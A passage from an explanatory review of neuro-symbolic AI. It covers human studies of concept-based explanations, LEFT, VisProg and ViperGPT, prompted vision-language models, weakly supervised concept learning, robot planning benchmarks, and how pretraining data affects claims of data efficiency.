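| Its answer and concepts that the user could change | 83% | 83% |

People did better on emails with any of the three kinds of help than with none. On sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts led to a statistically significant improvement. The three kinds didn't differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy in either experiment, so the results don't establish that showing concepts with the answer helps more than showing the answer alone. People shown concepts were also only slightly more accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time.

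Concepts could still be useful if they helped people notice when the model was wrong, and there was some evidence of this on emails. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts made correct judgements 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). On sparrows, the groups did not differ significantly when the model was wrong.

People mostly changed the right concepts, but they missed many errors. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the incorrect concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, they changed 22% of the incorrect concepts and 9% of the correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly higher than the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). Those who changed concepts may simply have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt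 that this fully explains the gain, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference on emails. They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actively use them.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, in which 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Among players with the more accurate model, those who also saw its concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only 13 people. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did, and they were not significantly more accurate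 than the rest.

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 clinicians to diagnose ten skin images each, using a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Clinicians who changed concepts were correct 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were correct 78.0% of the time. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, so human corrections had much less effect than the simulated corrections on knee X-rays might suggest. The clinicians who made no changes agreed with the model in 82% of cases, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign that they trusted it too much. All the clinicians saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts helped them.

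Some evidence from other settings is more positive. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommendation system whose accuracy rose by 20% to 47% when people edited its concepts. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues, with 15 people per condition, in which concept explanations improved people's later unaided play in two games. The experiment is evidence that concepts can help teach a skill, but not that they help people judge a model's answers.

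Controlled studies of people reading the traces of neuro-symbolic programs are even rarer. Subramanian and colleagues mention one from 2018, in which Ronghang Hu and colleagues asked people to rate the clarity of a module network's reasoning and to detect its failures from the modules' outputs. Most claims about interpretability are about a system's design rather than its effect on users, and even the designs often offer limited interpretability. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies into five levels of explainability by how readable the intermediate representations and decisions were. They placed 184 in the two lowest levels and concluded that the gains in explainability were "less evident than imagined".

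### The case for a faithful trace

Marra and colleagues point out that using rules only as a training penalty, as the semantic loss does, leaves no symbolic steps for a user to inspect or correct afterwards. They add that explanations matter most for diagnosing failures and deciding when to rely on a system, and may be optional once people trust it enough.

Concepts are harder to recover from an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the bird attributes from the internal activity of their standard network. These classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even accurate classifiers would not have let a user change one attribute and see how the answer changed.

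The null results above don't refute this defence, because they come from people who used a finished model for a few minutes. Developers have more time and can change the system itself, as TbD's designers did when its attention masks revealed faults. No experiment described here compares how quickly developers repair a system with and without a trace.

Even a faithful trace doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for the parts of an image that most affected each concept and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, while "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. They caution that their methods may not suit concept bottleneck models. Marra and colleagues suggest studying the network's part of the computation separately, for example by identifying the circuits in the network that produce each symbol.

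## Real images, language models and robots

The Concept Learner's designers could list every concept and operation in advance because a program had generated the CLEVR questions. Nobody can do that for photographs or homes, and the system's lead disappeared on real photographs. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly had language models list the concepts and operations. The resulting hybrids can take on new tasks with few examples, but they rely on networks trained on vast amounts of text and images. Those networks seem to account for most of the hybrids' accuracy on photographs.

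### The word list and the operations

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe the predefined DSL as the trade-off for their approach's advantages. The DSL includes both the operations, such as *filter*, and the concept symbols, such as *orange*. They consider a fixed set of concepts too restrictive for many real applications. For example, if "pen" is not on the list, the Concept Learner can't answer a question about pens, even if its object detector has drawn a box around one.

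They are less worried about the operations. They think properties, relations and actions, combined with set operations such as union and counting, are enough for a highly capable system in most domains. A general programming language such as Python would add loops and recursion, but it would make concepts harder to learn because training has to pass corrections back through every step of the program. Over a long loop, these corrections can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

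Designers therefore have two main options. They can keep the operations few and simple, so that the system can learn its concepts from answers, or they can allow any Python program and use pretrained recognition networks.

### A logical program for each question

LEFT, the system in *What's Left?*, takes the first option. Joy Hsu designed it with three of the Concept Learner's designers. GPT-3.5, a language model, translates each question into first-order logic, which combines terms such as "exists", "and" and "not" with variables that stand for objects. The examples in its prompt are about everyday things such as cats and apples, and none come from the test domains.

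Whenever GPT-3.5 uses a new concept, LEFT creates a small network to recognise it. The network scores single objects for a property such as "box" and pairs of objects for a relation such as "right". These networks learn from answers through a soft executor much like the Concept Learner's.

Consider the caption "There is a box right of a cylinder", which the Concept Learner's original DSL could not handle. In LEFT's language, it becomes:

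`exists(x, exists(y, box(x) and cylinder(y) and right(x, y)))`

Suppose an invented scene contains a box between two cylinders. Positive scores mean "yes" and negative scores mean "no". The table shows three of the nine pairs:

| x | y | box(x) | cylinder(y) | right(x, y) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Left cylinder | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Right cylinder | 4 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| Right cylinder | Left cylinder | −3 | 3 | 4 | −3 |

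"And" takes the minimum of the scores, and "exists" takes the maximum over all the objects. The highest result is 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.88, so the caption is probably true. The second cylinder causes no difficulty because $y$ can stand for any object. If the caption were false, training would lower the score for "right" in the first row, since that score determined the result.

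LEFT still uses hand-written operations, but the short list is the same in every domain. Two are mainly useful in particular domains. One turns the viewpoint to face an object, which can change what "left" means in a room, and the other carries out a robot action.

### Rooms, movements and human questions

*What's Left?* compares LEFT with earlier hybrids, which had a DSL for each domain, and with end-to-end networks. The robot scores are average rewards, and the others are accuracies.

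| Task | LEFT | Earlier hybrid | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| CLEVR images with questions written by people | 69.8% | 67.8% | 81.7% |
| Finding objects in scanned rooms, generated descriptions | 62.0% | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| Finding objects in scanned rooms, descriptions written by people | 48.5% | 52.6% | 43.0% |
| Questions about recorded human movements | 58.2% | 57.8% | 43.0% |
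| Packing objects with a robot arm | 79.3% | 79.7% | 70.8% |

LEFT did about as well as the earlier hybrids on most tasks, so a DSL designed for each domain seems to have added little. LEFT's results against end-to-end networks are mixed. The network that beat it on generated room descriptions had an easier task, with 485 object categories instead of 607. LEFT also received every object in the rooms as a separate point cloud, so it didn't have to find the objects itself.

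LEFT fell furthest behind the end-to-end network on the questions people wrote about CLEVR images. About 11% of GPT-3.5's programs did not run, and LEFT scored 78.8% on the rest. The end-to-end network may also have benefited from learning that "front" and "in front of" mean much the same thing, whereas LEFT trains a separate network for each phrase.

The gains in data efficiency extended to the scanned rooms. The table shows accuracy on the generated descriptions:

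| Share of training data | LEFT | Best end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| 1.5% | 52.1% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 57.9% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 59.1% | 52.8% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

LEFT did about as well with 1.5% of the training data as the best end-to-end network did with 10%. But its lead shrank from 24 points to 6 as the data increased, and it fell behind with the full training set. This fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge helps at first but general methods later overtake it.

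*What's Left?* reports that LEFT reached 94.1% accuracy on CLEVR with 10% of the training data, about 9 points more than MAC scored in Hudson and Manning's own test.

LEFT also handled three new tasks without further training, each with 100 test examples based on CLEVR images. It scored 94% at finding a described object, 75% on puzzles that require matching objects to several descriptions at once, and 87% at completing a pattern described in words. With correct programs instead of GPT-3.5's, it scored 100%, 92% and 100%. So most of the errors came from translating the language into programs, and the learned concepts transferred well.

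### Python programs that call pretrained networks

VisProg and ViperGPT use the second option and require no training. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) gave GPT-3 some hand-written programs as examples and had it write new ones for VisProg. These programs draw on 20 ready-made modules, such as a face detector and an image classifier.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a language model trained on code, to write ordinary Python. One question about a photograph is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program finds eight muffins and two children, and divides to get four. Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal split, so nobody had to define the word in a domain-specific language.

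VisProg and ViperGPT each include a network that can answer questions about images on its own, so the natural baseline is that network alone. On a sample of questions from GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5% by voting over five runs, compared with 47.8% for its question-answering network, ViLT. A single VisProg run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for its network, BLIP-2. On OK-VQA, where questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. Systems trained on these datasets scored higher, up to 72.1% on GQA and 58.8% on OK-VQA.

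Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, found that even ViperGPT's modest gains depended on its designers choosing different modules for each task. When they made all the modules available for every task, ViperGPT went from leading BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on these two datasets to trailing it by 0.8. A version with BLIP-2 as its only module kept 95% of ViperGPT's performance on questions with free-form answers.

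Khandelwal and colleagues also replaced ViperGPT's Python program with follow-up questions in plain English. This method kept 92% of the performance of ViperGPT's BLIP-2-only version on free-form answers, and scored 4 and 17 points higher than that version on two multiple-choice tests. They could not reproduce ViperGPT exactly because they did not have its original task-specific prompts. Programs did help on one multiple-choice test, where ViperGPT scored 52.9% and BLIP-2 alone scored 26.2%.

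VisProg provides some evidence that traces are useful. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected the traces of about 100 examples per task and found, for instance, that incorrect programs caused errors in 16% of the GQA sample. When instructions were reworded with the help of the traces, such as by changing "item" to "kitchen appliance", the F1 score for naming objects rose from 63.7% to 75.7%, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. They did not test instructions reworded without the traces, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the traces.

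Neither VisProg nor ViperGPT matched LEFT on its three new CLEVR tasks. VisProg scored between 27% and 51%, and ViperGPT between 4% and 34%. Many of ViperGPT's programs failed to run. LEFT had trained on CLEVR images and the other two had not, so the comparison mainly shows the value of learning concepts from the domain.

### Prompted models in place of trained ones

Vision-language models have since become good enough to replace the trained network in some hybrids. In *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) compared Scallop, a trained hybrid, with general models that were given only a prompt and a few examples. The general models extracted the symbols, and a program then computed the answer.

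| Task | Scallop | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family relationships in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 81.1% | 50.9% |

The prompted models won on two of the five tasks, and larger models generally did better. The Concept Learner scored about 99% on the full CLEVR dataset, so the CLEVR result is weaker evidence against trained hybrids than it seems.

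Some of Scallop's lead in identifying leaves may also come from symbols that don't match the images. Stein and colleagues asked ten people to check leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and a prompted model had not. They judged Scallop's description of the leaf's edge wrong in 58.8% of cases and its description of the shape wrong in 60.0%. In another test, adding a little noise to images of digits lowered Scallop's accuracy below the prompted models', though the digits were still almost as easy to see.

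When Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the symbols and a program did the reasoning, accuracy on CLEVR was still higher, and more stable as questions became longer, than when Gemini reasoned in words. But people had supplied the program, so that method started with more prior knowledge. Stein and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols and program a task needs.

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, tried to automate that decision. Their method receives 12 or 20 images, half of which follow a hidden rule, such as containing both a birthday cake and candles. A vision-language model proposes relevant words and describes each image with them. A search then looks for the program that best separates the two groups, and gives words that are typical of the positive images a higher probability:

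$$P(e) \propto \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of positive and negative images in which the word $e$ occurs, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive images. If "candles" occurs in all six positive images and two negative ones, its weight is 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. A word that occurs in three of the six positive images and no negative ones has a weight of 0.5.

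Across five datasets, three of them made up of real-world puzzle images, this method raised the average accuracy of InternVL3-8B from 57.4% to 70.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The same model did the perception both times, so the gain must come from how the method organises the task, including the search. Smaller models tended to gain the most. The word list is no longer fixed, but Wüst and colleagues still wrote the operations by hand, and they tested models far weaker than the best of late 2026.

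### Concepts from 700 labelled images

A designer who doesn't want to depend on a large pretrained model can label a small share of the images instead. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a network to divide CLEVR images into objects and reconstruct them, and gave it labels for only some of the 70,000 images:

| Labelled images | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
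|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 88.1% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 21.8% |
| 10,500 (15%) | 97.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| 70,000 (100%) | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |

With 700 labelled images, the network learned size fairly well but was not much better than chance at colour, which has eight possible values. A separate program, Popper, then searched for logical rules based on the network's output. It found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" even with 1% of the labels. It needed about 25% to find a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It could not find a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube with 25% of the labels, but could with 75%.

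Errors accumulate when a rule depends on several concepts. The rule about two spheres involves two sizes, two colours and two shapes. If errors were independent, the network would get all six right about 2% of the time with 1% of the labels, and 45% of the time with 25% of the labels. A symbolic reasoner can tolerate some noise, but it can't recover information that the perception network has lost.

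Tiwari and colleagues also tested the network on photographs of skin lesions. After training with 1% of the labels from one collection, it classified lesions in another as malignant or benign with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. On the original collection, however, it scored 65.7% and DINOv2 scored 81.5%. With the larger training sets, which had 15% or more of the labels, DINOv2 was also better on the new collection.

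### Planning for robots

In robotics, a concept can also be an action. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu represent "put left of" as a precondition (the robot is holding the object), an intended result (the object is to the left of another), and a learned controller that produces the movement. Because both conditions use ordinary concepts such as "left of", a robot can reuse concepts learned from pictures.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe two systems of this kind from 2023. One, by Kalithasan and colleagues, transfers visual concepts learned from images and then learns how to move objects by reinforcement learning. The other uses large pretrained vision-language models to recognise objects. Mao and colleagues report that it learns from less data than ordinary fine-tuning and works better on unseen objects and tasks. They give no figures for either system.

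*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with π0 on the Tower of Hanoi. A simulated robot arm had to move a stack of blocks from one platform to another without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The hybrid uses a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers tested π0 both on its own and with a correct plan, given one step at a time.

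| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy, in megajoules | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

The difference on three blocks could come from how reliably each system moves a single block, rather than from planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each succeeded independently at the single-block rate, π0 would finish $0.87^7$ = 38% of games and the hybrid $0.99^7$ = 93%, which is close to the actual results. Duggan and colleagues also found that π0 failed mainly because it could not grasp or place blocks accurately enough, and that giving it a correct plan didn't help.

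The four-block test is more informative about abstraction. Both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the movements for three blocks, even when given a plan that started differently. The hybrid had been trained only on single stacking moves, never on a full game, but its planner could apply the rules it had learned to a fourth block.

The hybrid also had extra information, because people had labelled the transitions between states in its demonstrations, and these labels showed which moves were possible. The π0 training code applied an unsuitable conversion to the data, although Duggan and colleagues report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. The task was also a puzzle with exact rules, which is ideal for a planner.

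*SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning for part of a real robot's work and a vision-language-action model for the rest. In three pick-and-place tasks, this reduced energy use per successful trial by 29.1% with one model and 52.4% with another. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds a symbolic plan to a vision-language-action model and reports a 60% success rate over 100 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 40% for a different model without a plan.

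*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a vision-language model to extract the relevant facts and a planner to choose the actions. The system succeeded in at least 90% of tasks in two simulated household environments, far more than when the vision-language model chose the actions itself.

### How to count pretraining data

The claim that these systems need "few training examples" is ambiguous, because the count can leave out pretraining data. In the study by Stein and colleagues, the prompted models needed only two examples for CLEVR, fewer than any trained hybrid, but they had already learned from internet-scale data. LEFT's training sets also don't include the text that GPT-3.5 learned from.

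One way to account for this is to spread the pretraining over all the tasks that use it. If a model was pretrained on $P$ examples, serves $K$ tasks, and needs $m$ further examples for each, the average is

$$\frac{P}{K} + m$$

examples per task. Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is a billion and $m$ is 100. With a thousand tasks, the average is about a million examples, more than the 700,000 questions in CLEVR's training set. With ten million tasks, it is only 200.

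A company that can download a pretrained model mainly needs to know $m$, because that is the data it has to collect. Someone comparing how efficiently two methods learn also has to include $P$, unless both use the same pretrained model. Wüst and colleagues tested the same vision-language model with and without their method, so their comparison can leave $P$ out. $P$ does matter when comparing LEFT with MAC, because only LEFT had a language model to translate the questions, and when comparing ViperGPT with BLIP-2, because ViperGPT also had Codex to write its programs and several other pretrained networks to run them.

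In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the imbalance instead favored π0, which had large-scale pretraining as well as six times as many demonstrations as the hybrid (300 versus 50). The demonstration counts therefore understate how much less data the hybrid used. The energy figures also leave out π0's pretraining, though that pretraining serves other tasks too.

Pretraining also helps less where suitable data is scarce. *What's Left?* notes that some domains, such as human motion, had no ready-made recognition networks, so LEFT had to learn those concepts from the task's own data. LEFT's large lead on the scanned rooms with 0.5% of the training data is therefore stronger evidence for data efficiency than a high score on photographs, where a pretrained network may already recognise most of the objects.
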